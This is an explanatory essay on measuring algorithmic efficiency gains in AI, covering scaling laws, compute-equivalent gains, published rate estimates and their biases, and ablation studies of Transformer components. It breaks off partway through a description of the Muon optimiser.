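# One-time and repeated gains in the algorithmic efficiency of AI

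## What an efficiency gain is and when it counts as repeated

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance an AI system gets out of a given amount of computation. It rises when developers find a better network design, cleaner training data or a more efficient way to do the same arithmetic, so that a new model matches an old one with a fraction of the computation. Nobody knows exactly how fast it rises. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, collected estimates of the yearly gain whose error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x.

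The word "efficiency" covers several kinds of gain that behave differently over time. A chip cannot deliver more than 100% of its rated speed, so a developer who already gets 50% can double that figure only once. No one has identified a comparable limit for better network designs. Yet Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many forecasts assume training efficiency grows along one smooth exponential, regardless of how much computation is used.

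### Loss, compute and the scaling curve

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are a large set of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts the next token over a vast body of text, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the true next token more probable. The model is usually scored by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true next token, averaged over text held back from training. A lower loss is better, and a model that typically gives the right token a one-in-ten chance has a loss of about 2.3.

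Loss has a drawback as a measure because its value depends on the text and how that text is split into tokens. Patel and Han (2026) faced this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* when they compared models trained on different collections of text. They scored the models on benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, although this made the results noisier.

How loss responds to scale is fairly regular. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls along a power law as parameters, data or training compute grow, so long as the other inputs do not hold it back. Training compute here means the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, gives the general form:

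L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve and α its steepness. A plot of the logarithm of the loss above the floor against the logarithm of compute is a nearly straight line with slope −α. The line describes only the measured range, and its slope differs between experiments. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted no floor, got an α of about 0.05. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted a floor of 1.9 and got 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

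When the exponent is as small as 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%. A new method that lowers the loss by 1% is therefore worth about 1.2 times the compute. Small differences in loss can take a lot of extra compute to match, which is a good reason to express them in terms of compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also supplied the standard way of counting it. Running one token forward through a model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for N parameters. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much as the forward one. That makes 6N operations per training token and, over D tokens,

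C = 6ND

A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The rule is a good approximation for short contexts but not for very long ones, because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in its context, known as attention. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, the omitted work equals the work the rule includes when the context length in tokens is twelve times the model's width (the number of values it carries for each token). For a width of 10,000, this happens at 120,000 tokens.

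### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much compute the old method, called the reference method, needs to match it at a stated level of performance. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure the performance of a model trained with compute C by the old method, and of one trained with the same compute by the new method. They then estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would have reached the new method's score. The gain is C′/C.

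Suppose training a model takes 10^24 FLOP with an old method, and a new method reaches the same loss with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The efficiency gain is 4x. A developer can use the new method to reach the same loss with less compute, or can still use the full 10^24 FLOP and train a better model. Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the gain, so in the second case it is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The resulting model matches what the old method would have produced with four times the compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, its loss is about 7% lower than the original model's.

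*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) splits effective compute further into effective parameters and effective data, following the formula C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a new method makes each parameter as useful as 1.6 old ones and each token as useful as 2.5 old ones, effective parameters rise 1.6x, effective data rises 2.5x, and effective compute rises by their product, again 4x.

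Estimates over several years need more care. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how fast AI may advance, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-4. Training compute grew roughly 10,000-fold between them, and the essay adds a gain of about 80x from better algorithms, which together would make effective compute some 800,000 times larger. The 10,000 comes from estimates of the two training runs, while the 80 is an annual rate of 3x compounded over four years. That compounding is valid only if each year's improvements came on top of the previous year's.

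A method that saves training compute can increase the compute needed to run the model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that prompting a model to reason step by step improved results on many benchmarks as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would. It also took about ten times as much compute to produce each answer. Distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of a stronger one, only partly fits the definition of an efficiency gain. It lets a developer reach an existing level of performance with much less compute. But as Epoch AI notes, a developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP to train cannot use distillation to exceed that model's capabilities with the same amount of compute. Multiplying the developer's budget by the gain would therefore overstate how capable a model it could train this way.

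### From operations to money

Some channels never show up in a count of operations. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase "compute multiplier" for anything that buys the same score for less: with a 2x multiplier, 40% on some coding task costs $5 million instead of $10 million. His examples, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes at length, include running a model more efficiently on the same hardware. That saves money without removing a single operation. To see where each channel acts, one has to write out the cost:

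training cost = 6 × N × D × P / (S × U)

N is now the number of active parameters, those the model uses for each token, because some designs leave most of their parameters idle. D is the number of training tokens. S is the chip's peak speed in operations per hour, which depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number (the precision). U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieves, and P is the price of a chip-hour.

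Suppose the model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens is trained on chips that peak at 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% utilisation and cost $2 an hour. The run needs about 42,000 chip-hours and costs about $83,000. Doubling the peak speed (S) or the utilisation (U) would halve the cost. Halving the number of parameters (N) or tokens (D) would do the same, if performance did not suffer.

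Developers who own their chips have to calculate P. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) calculates it from depreciation, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, equipment worth $30,000 per chip at the start of a run loses about $1.10 of value per chip for every hour of training. If P falls because chips got cheaper, that is hardware progress and should not be counted as an algorithmic gain.

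The cost of one answer has almost the same form. There is no backward pass, so the 6 becomes a 2, and the number of sequential passes through the model comes in as a new factor, K:

cost of an answer = 2 × N × M × K × P / (S × U)

M is the number of tokens the model processes on each pass, and K is the number of passes. An ordinary language model generates one token per pass, so M is 1 and K is the number of tokens in the answer (leaving aside the work of reading the question). Other designs generate many tokens per pass and need fewer passes. They reduce the total arithmetic only if K falls by a larger factor than M rises, but they may reduce waiting time either way.

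Each channel now has its place.

| Channel | Factor it changes | Arithmetic limit |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | N and D needed for a given performance | None known |
| Sparsity | N, through the share of parameters active per token | None known |
| Data quality | D needed for a given performance | None known |
| Precision | S, through the number of bits | Bits cannot fall below 1 |
| Utilisation | U | Cannot exceed 1 |
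| Iteration count | K | Cannot fall below 1 |
| Distillation | N for each answer; N and D for training the cheaper model | None known |

The limits in the last column imply a maximum gain for each factor. Raising utilisation from 40% can gain at most 2.5x. Reducing precision from 16 bits can gain at most 16x, and only if the chip doubles its speed every time the bits halve and the model still works at 1 bit. Cutting the number of passes in a system that needs 50 can gain at most 50x, with the work per pass held constant. N and D cannot fall below 1 either, but with billions of parameters and trillions of tokens, this limit has no practical effect.

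*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues from these ceilings that hardware-specific tuning can't produce endless growth. Its author, who disclaims any expertise in training models, guesses that such tuning might yield 20x over a careless first version and perhaps 3x over a version that is a few months old. Even if those guesses are wrong, the ceilings rule out a gain of 10x every two years forever.

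The essay also describes an easy way to count the same thing twice. Suppose a company runs at 60% utilisation, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the chips now wait on one another. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. They may well record this real work as a 1.5x gain, but U in the formula is back where it began. An outsider who multiplies the growth in chips by a 1.5x "algorithmic" gain gets a total that is 50% too high.

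A gain with no entry in the last column can still run out. Data is the clearest example. The formula sets no minimum for D, but Patel and Han observe that most of the collections they tested are selections from the same scrape of the web, and they describe further selection as using up a finite stock. Architecture might likewise yield one large gain and then very little for a decade. The formula implies that certain channels must stop, but evidence is needed to determine whether the others continue.

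### Four patterns over time

A one-time gain is a fixed multiplier that a developer gets only once from adopting a method. Suppose the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by 20% a year for unrelated reasons, from $100 million to $80 million to $64 million. At the end of the second year, developers adopt a method with a 2x gain, and the cost drops to $32 million. It then keeps falling by 20% a year, to about $20.5 million two years later. Every later run costs half what it would have cost without the method, but the rate of decline is unchanged. On a logarithmic chart, the line steps down once and then continues parallel to its old course.

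The cost nevertheless fell by an average of 33% a year over those four years. Projecting that average over four more years gives a cost of $4.2 million, half the true figure of $8.4 million, because the projection includes a second halving that nobody discovered.

A bounded series is a succession of gains in one channel that approaches a known limit. For example, if utilisation climbs from 30% to 45%, 60%, 75% and 90%, the successive gains are 1.5x, 1.33x, 1.25x and 1.2x, shrinking even though each step adds 15 percentage points. Together these gains multiply to 3x, and reaching 100% would add only a further 1.11x. In its early years, such a series can look like steady progress.

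A repeated gain needs new improvements that keep arriving and keep their value when developers combine them. The improvements need not be large. Amodei, cited in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, says leading companies frequently find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x. Ten improvements of 1.2x give a 6.2x gain if their effects multiply fully. Ho and colleagues build this pattern into their main equation, where effective parameters and effective data grow exponentially with the calendar year. This is a convenient way to estimate an average rate over the past, but it cannot by itself show that many improvements produced that average or that more are on the way.

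The remaining pattern is the scale-dependent gain, where one discovery has a multiplier that changes with training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates it with an imaginary method worth 2x at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000x at 10^25. The scaling curve makes clear how this can happen. If the old and new methods have the same exponent α, their lines on the logarithmic chart are parallel and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new line is steeper, with exponent β, the gain grows in proportion to

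C^(1 − α/β)

With an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.06, the gain grows as compute to the power of one sixth, so a million times more compute makes it ten times larger. A single number for the gain then means little without the scale at which it was measured. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, and use "multiplier" only for its value at a particular amount of compute.

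A one-time gain that grows with scale can look like a repeated gain over the years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical world that switches to the Transformer in 2018 and changes no algorithms afterwards, while its training runs keep growing. If the Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, measured progress relative to the old design will include an extra 10x over those years, or about 39% a year. There will be no measured progress relative to the 2018 Transformer. The advantage over the old design would also stop growing if the training runs stopped growing.

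Past rates of efficiency gain can be a very poor guide to future gains, as an example with two channels shows. In channel A, developers halve the precision of their models twice in four years, which gives at most 4x, and then can go no lower without ruining the models. Channel B yields new improvements worth 1.3x every year.

| Year | A, if its early rate continued | A in fact | B |
|---|---|---|---|
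| 2 | 2x | 2x | 1.7x |
| 4 | 4x | 4x | 2.9x |
| 6 | 8x | 4x | 4.8x |
| 8 | 16x | 4x | 8.2x |
| 10 | 32x | 4x | 13.8x |

After four years A leads by 4x to 2.9x, but B overtakes it early in the sixth year and reaches about 14x by the tenth, when A is still at 4x. An observer with only the four-year record would expect A to stay ahead, and extending A's rate to year ten would give 32x. The observer could have caught this mistake at year four, because a 32x gain requires halving 16 bits five times, which would leave half a bit.

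The mistake is harder to catch for someone who sees only the total, because they can't tell from it that A has already finished. By year four, the two channels together have given 11.4x, or 1.84x a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 440x by year ten, but the true figure is 55x, one-eighth of that.

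## Long-run trends estimated from past models

Most published rates of algorithmic progress are totals of this kind. Researchers estimate a yearly rate from models that other people trained over many years. For each model, they need the training compute, a measure of performance and the release date.

An early and much-cited figure comes from image recognition. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented popular open-source designs from after 2012 and measured how much compute they needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of that year. By 2019 matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, as Ho and colleagues recount. That is about 1.7x a year, or a halving roughly every 16 months. The rate varied a good deal by task. On translation from English to French, Hernandez and Brown found that a Transformer from 2017 needed 61 times less compute than a design from 2014, which is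 almost 4x a year.

Researchers can afford to rerun old training recipes for small image classifiers, but large language models are too expensive to retrain this way. Later studies have therefore mostly relied on published scores and estimates of training compute. Ho and colleagues applied the fixed-target approach to such data, using three language models from 2019 to 2021 as targets. They found a halving time of 14.9 months for models about as good as Megatron-LM, 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2, and 6.9 months at the level of Gopher. Because the result varied by a factor of 2.5 with the choice of target, they focused on a different method.

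### One equation for 231 models

Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models from about 200 papers, and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and all have scores on one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. For 231 of them the papers supplied everything the analysis needed. To stop a few papers from dominating, Ho and colleagues kept at most three models from each, which removed about 50 more. They then fitted a single equation to the rest:

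L = L∞ + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the size of the training data in tokens, and t the release date in years after a reference date. Without the two exponential factors, the formula is an ordinary scaling law, with one term for the loss from too small a model and another for the loss from too little data. The exponents α and β set how quickly each term shrinks. The factors with a and b make each parameter and each token more effective over time. Because training compute is 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

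Bigger models also tend to be newer, so the fit can separate the effects of scale and time only by using models trained with unusual amounts of compute for their year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) had applied the same approach to image classifiers and estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. In an online discussion of the paper, its authors explained why models with unusual amounts of compute for their year are scarce. Techniques for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down, so developers have little reason to perfect small models. They expected this to bias their results towards overstating the role of scale.

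For language models, Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the equation by checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals an efficiency gain of 2.7x per year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x.

That interval is probably too narrow. In the version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, the preferred variant gives a halving time of 6.1 months, while pooling the variants gives 7.5 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 22.5. The estimate also depends on how D is defined. When they counted every token a model saw in training, including repeats, the halving time fell to 3.5 months if they dropped models with an unknown number of repeats, and rose to 9.1 months if they kept those models and assumed a single pass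 through the data.

Ho and colleagues obtained their figure of a 22,000x gain by extrapolating their estimated rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. They note that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of 22,000x, or even of 10,000x. Such a pair is unlikely to exist, because early researchers probably did not spend very large amounts of compute on the old designs. Compounding over nine years also magnifies small differences in the halving time. A gain of 22,000x requires a halving time of about 7.5 months. A halving time of 8.4 months gives 7,400x, and the two ends of the original 95% interval give about 190x and 17 million x. Experiments at several scales are needed to determine whether one scale-dependent gain could account for much of the total.

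Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to estimate how much of the improvement in performance came from scaling and how much from algorithms. The technique averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Scaling accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network (a design that reads text one token at a time) and an improved one from 2016, and about 7% between a 2018 Transformer and OpenAI's GPT-3.

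The software share falls whenever growth in compute spending speeds up while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, so that drop does not show that algorithmic progress slowed. Ho and colleagues found no clear fall in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress after 2018. According to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a set of notes on such estimates, lead author Anson Ho later said that the drop is not robust. He informally put the software share at about 50%, partly because he included post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length.

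### Later estimates

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure, and the 2024 study left out post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a general capability score. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, which let them compare models that never took the same test. Then they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + q

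where k is what a model gains from extra compute when the recipe stays the same, and q is the quality of the recipe, meaning algorithms and data together. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, q rose by 0.297 a year. The increase in compute that would have produced the same rise is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

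A small error in k changes the estimate a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The estimate is 4x a year with the value from the Llama 2 models alone, and 20x with the value from Llama 3.1. Together, the intervals for the three generations run from 1x to 50x. The 2025 paper treats the Llama 3.1 figure as doubtful but finds no strong reason to exclude it. Following the models with the highest q instead of the most capable ones gives a central estimate of 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

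Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from the time horizon, a measure by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that an AI system completes half the time. Their estimate of algorithmic progress is what remains after they subtract the growth of compute. The logic is easy to follow with rounded numbers:

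- The horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is 3.3x a year.
- Within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the horizon grew as compute to the power 0.454. At that exponent, a fixed recipe would need 13.7x more compute each year to keep up.
- If training compute actually grew 4x a year, better algorithms and data have to supply the other 3.4x.

The paper's own figure is 3.5x, with a 95% interval of about 2x to 37x. Any error in the horizon or the compute estimates carries over into the remainder. If the doubling time were four months, which METR's researchers thought possible from 2024 on, the same calculation would leave a remainder of 24x.

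The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher divided an index that averages ten benchmarks into fixed targets five points apart. For each target, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them to get a yearly rate of efficiency gain. The median rate was 16x, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 57x. The rates for single targets ranged from 2x to about 30,000x, which gives little reason to trust any one of them.

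Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up can run faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train on the outputs of models that already have the capability. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2025 benchmark paper, objected in the comments that later models are also more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. But he agreed that 3x a year is too low for catch-up.

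Two more figures are guesses by informed people. Dario Amodei put the rate at "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, in a passage that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes. Reaching 4x in a year would take two of his compute multipliers at 2x each, or between seven and eight at 1.2x, if they combine fully. He also counts savings from running the same operations more cheaply, so his figure measures something slightly different from the others. Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10x in a 2026 post for Epoch AI, with all training compute included.

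| Estimate | Measure of performance | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet-level image recognition | 1.7x | – |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Image recognition | 2.5x | 1.4–8x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, first version | Loss on text | 2.7x | 1.8–6.3x (95%) |
| The same, as Epoch AI listed it in 2026 | Loss on text | 3x | 1.5–64x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6x | 1–50x (across three model families) |
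| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | 3.5x | 2–37x (95%) |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | Catch-up on ten benchmarks | 20x | 2–200x (80%) |
| Amodei, 2025 | Informal | 4x | – |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Informal, all training | 10x | 2–50x (80%) |

The rows are less independent than they look, because several rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the Llama 3.1 models affect two of the central figures for 2025. Still, every central rate in the table is 1.7x or higher, and some direct comparisons also point to fast progress. Anson Ho notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, does far better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, though the two used about the same training compute. He derives a rate of 2x to 5x a year from such cases. He also has doubts about his own guess, because 10x a year implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and the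 Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have designs that look fairly similar.

### When laboratories differ in quality

The 2024 equation has a more basic problem. It gives every model released on the same day the same algorithms, whether the model comes from a leading company or a university group. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what can go wrong if this is false. He simplifies the equation to its data term and adds a quantity ε for how much better or worse a developer's software is than the average for its year. In logarithms,

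ln L = constant − β ln D − βb t − βε

The researcher sees D and t but not ε. This would do little harm if ε were random noise, but developers choose how much data and compute to use after small experiments have shown them how good their software is. If the developers with the best software also train on the most data, their low losses come partly from software, but the fit attributes them entirely to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress b, which is the time coefficient divided by β, is too low. The bias is reversed if developers with good software feel less need to scale up because they are already ahead.

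Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and data sizes from the 2024 study and set the true rate at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and data size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

He suspects that the real bias is upward. In experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got 0.04. If 0.37 is right and the time coefficient is unchanged, the estimated growth rate is nine times too high. Dividing the exponent by nine would reduce the total gain from 2.7x a year to only about 1.1x, and lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

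Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two exponents are hard to compare. The 0.37 describes loss above the floor L∞. Ho and colleagues fitted the 0.04 to total loss, which falls more slowly in proportion because the floor never shrinks. They tried adding a floor and still got 0.04, but the fit put the floor at about zero, so we learn little from this check. Their explanation is that most of their models lie in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling curves look similar. I would treat the ninefold figure as a sign of how far off the method could be, not as a correction to the estimate.

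Scher's data has the same weakness. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the set to reach 45 points. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, but this gap does not reflect a tenfold improvement discovered that week. When Shah suggested that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the results, Scher removed both. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and Shah withdrew the point.

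The two later papers estimate the effect of compute within single model families. This avoids part of Whitfill's problem, because all models in a family share a recipe, but it leaves very small samples. The papers' trends over time also still mix developers of different quality.

### Several histories behind one line

Even a perfectly measured total would leave open where the gains came from. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and measured efficiency doubles every year for nine years. At least three different histories fit:

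| What happened | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 9 | Year 12, if training runs stop growing after year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three new improvements of 1.26x every year | 8x | 64x | 512x | 4,096x if they keep coming |
| One 8x step every three years | 8x | 64x | 512x | 4,096x with another step, 512x without |
| One discovery whose gain grows as the square root of compute | 8x | 64x | 512x | 512x |

Between steps, the stepped history differs from the smooth line by at most 8x. A researcher could easily miss a gap of this size, because models a week apart differ tenfold. The third history needs no new ideas after the first year.

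The 2024 data don't show which of these histories is right. Ho and colleagues tested variants in which the exponents change over time, so that the scaling curve gets steeper instead of shifting sideways, and these predicted left-out models nearly as well as the preferred variant. They also looked for a change of pace at each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017 stood out, and they warn that the test is too weak to rule out smaller changes. When they gave Transformers a separate term, they estimated that the design gave a 7.2x gain, with a 95% interval of 3.3x to 45.7x, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. But that term lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale, so it could not have captured a gain that grew strongly with compute. The gain it implies rises only from 6.6x at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2x at 10^25 FLOP.

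The compute needed to reach a fixed score gives slightly better evidence of whether gains are repeated. Once developers have adopted a scale-dependent method, the compute it needs to reach a given score stops falling, however large training runs become. In Scher's data, the least compute used to reach 20 points kept falling by about 8.6x a year from March 2023 to July 2025, through eight record-setting models. A single discovery that everyone had already adopted by 2023 would not produce this decline. A series of discoveries would, but so would better data, distillation from stronger models, or slow adoption of old ideas.

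The 2024 equation estimates separate gains for parameters and data, but it does not reliably show how much each contributed. The central coefficients imply that parameters became about 6% more effective each year and data about 2.5x, which would attribute nearly all progress to data, but neither gain differs reliably from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to 1,000 resampled versions of their dataset, a higher estimate for one went with a lower estimate for the other, and only the combined gain was positive in about 95% of cases. With the extra term for Transformers, the central coefficients imply that parameters became 36% less effective each year while data became 6.7x more effective. Anson Ho has since written for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure could even attribute most of the gain to parameters.

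Even a reliable split would not show whether developers got more from each token by choosing better text or by finding an algorithm that learns more from the same text, because the equation has a single factor, b, for both.

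## Tests of single changes at a fixed training scale

Testing components one at a time shows more directly where the gains came from. In an ablation, a researcher replaces one component of a complete model with an older one, trains the altered model from scratch and measures how many times as much compute it needs to reach the same loss as the original. This multiple is the component's compute-equivalent gain. Both runs use the same data and come from the same team, so differences between laboratories can't distort the comparison. But the result holds only at the scale tested and in combination with that model's other components.

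### Ablating the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues ran such tests on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. A model with this loss is very weak and typically gives the right token a probability of about one in 200.

| Component | Newer version | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17x |
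| Positional encoding | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44x |
| Place of normalisation | Before each layer | After each layer | 1.87x |
| Type of normalisation | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Inverse square root | Under 1.05x |
| Optimiser | AdamW | SGD | 1.67x |

Normalisation rescales the values inside the network to keep them in a steady range, and moving it from after each layer to before it gave the largest gain. Positional encoding supplies word order. The original Transformer added a fixed pattern of waves to each token, while the rotary method rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's position. An activation function is the simple nonlinear step between two matrix multiplications. The learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of parameter adjustments at each stage of training, hardly mattered.

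No single change produced a 2x efficiency gain. Some of the changes are more useful to developers than their measured gains indicate, because they also make large training runs less likely to fail. Tests on a tiny model don't measure that benefit, since a tiny model trains without much trouble with or without the changes.

### Why separate gains do not multiply

The activation function, positional encoding, normalisation and schedule in the table all changed after the first Transformer of 2017. Multiplying the gains from each change tested separately gives 3.55x, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four at once, they measured a combined gain of only 1.33x.

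They found the same problem when they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent design that Transformers replaced. The measured gain was 7.9x, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x. Both products are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the four newer changes.

They attribute this to components working well in sets. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T. Suppose two new components help only when a model has both. The model needs 100 units of compute with both components and 150 if either or both are missing. Ablating each component separately gives an apparent gain of 1.5x. Multiplying the two gains gives 2.25x, but the actual gain from the pair is only 1.5x.

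Papers that introduce a technique often measure its gain by adding it to an older model. Multiplying these gains can overstate their combined effect. For example, two techniques that fix the same weakness might each give a 1.5x gain alone, but still only 1.5x together. Anyone who multiplies gains from separate papers therefore needs to check the result with at least one training run that combines all the techniques.

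The size of the correction is less certain. The 1.33x comes from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted across several model sizes, while the separate gains come from individual training runs. When they also used individual runs to test the four changes together, the gain was 2.7x, much closer to 3.55x.

They also took rough estimates from the literature for three things they did not test: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9x gives about 76x. This total is probably generous, because it again multiplies separate gains, yet it is almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to changes whose gains grow with scale, for which they ran separate experiments.

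### Changes that need scale and changes that do not

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted innovations by whether their effect depends on scale. They call those that do compute-dependent, including any that do harm at low compute, and the rest compute-independent. Using published results, they estimated gains of about 1.7x each for layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which they classed as compute-independent. Their estimates for the compute-dependent group were much larger, including 20–50x for the Transformer and 7–11x for mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture of experts at 2x at most.

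They then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each and counted the steps each variant needed to match the unmodified model.

| Change | Group | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
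| All three together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

The last two methods reduce the memory or arithmetic needed for attention, and both did less damage in the larger model, as the theory predicts. But neither produced a gain above 1x, so the experiment does not show that they improve efficiency at scale. One of the numbers also looks wrong. The larger model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified one (3.42 against 3.54), which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1x.

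The independent group fits the classification less well, because its combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to show whether that decline would continue. FlashAttention changes how the chip carries out attention but not what it computes, so its 1.06x result is probably noise, and the other results may be off by a similar amount.

The separate gains nearly multiplied here. In the smaller model, the product of the three individual gains is 3.65x, and the measured gain from all three changes together is 3.48x. This only weakly contradicts Gundlach and colleagues, because only two of the three changes affect learning.

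Henry Josephson, one of the paper's authors, wrote for Epoch AI that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical cumulative gain. That figure depends on the estimates from the literature, especially the one for the Transformer, not on these experiments.

### Optimisers and the case of Muon

Optimisers differ in how they adjust a model's parameters during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter to lower the loss, in proportion to how strongly the loss responds to it. Adam also keeps a running average of the size of those responses and divides by it, so that parameters with a weak effect on the loss still move. AdamW is a close variant of Adam, and Gundlach and colleagues found no notable difference between the two.

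Their 1.67x gain of AdamW over SGD depends a good deal on the settings. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer using SGD with batches of more than 128 text samples, and they cite later work in which careful settings almost eliminated the difference. The measured gain from an optimiser therefore depends partly on how much effort went into tuning the one it is compared with.

Muon is the most prominent recent challenger. It treats the adjustments for a whole matrix of parameters together. Linear algebra can write such a matrix G as U × S × Vᵀ, where S lists how strongly the adjustment acts in each of several independent directions. A few directions can dominate, so Muon replaces G with approximately U × Vᵀ, which gives all of them about the same strength. Computing U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix down and applies a polynomial five times,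 which changes each strength s to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

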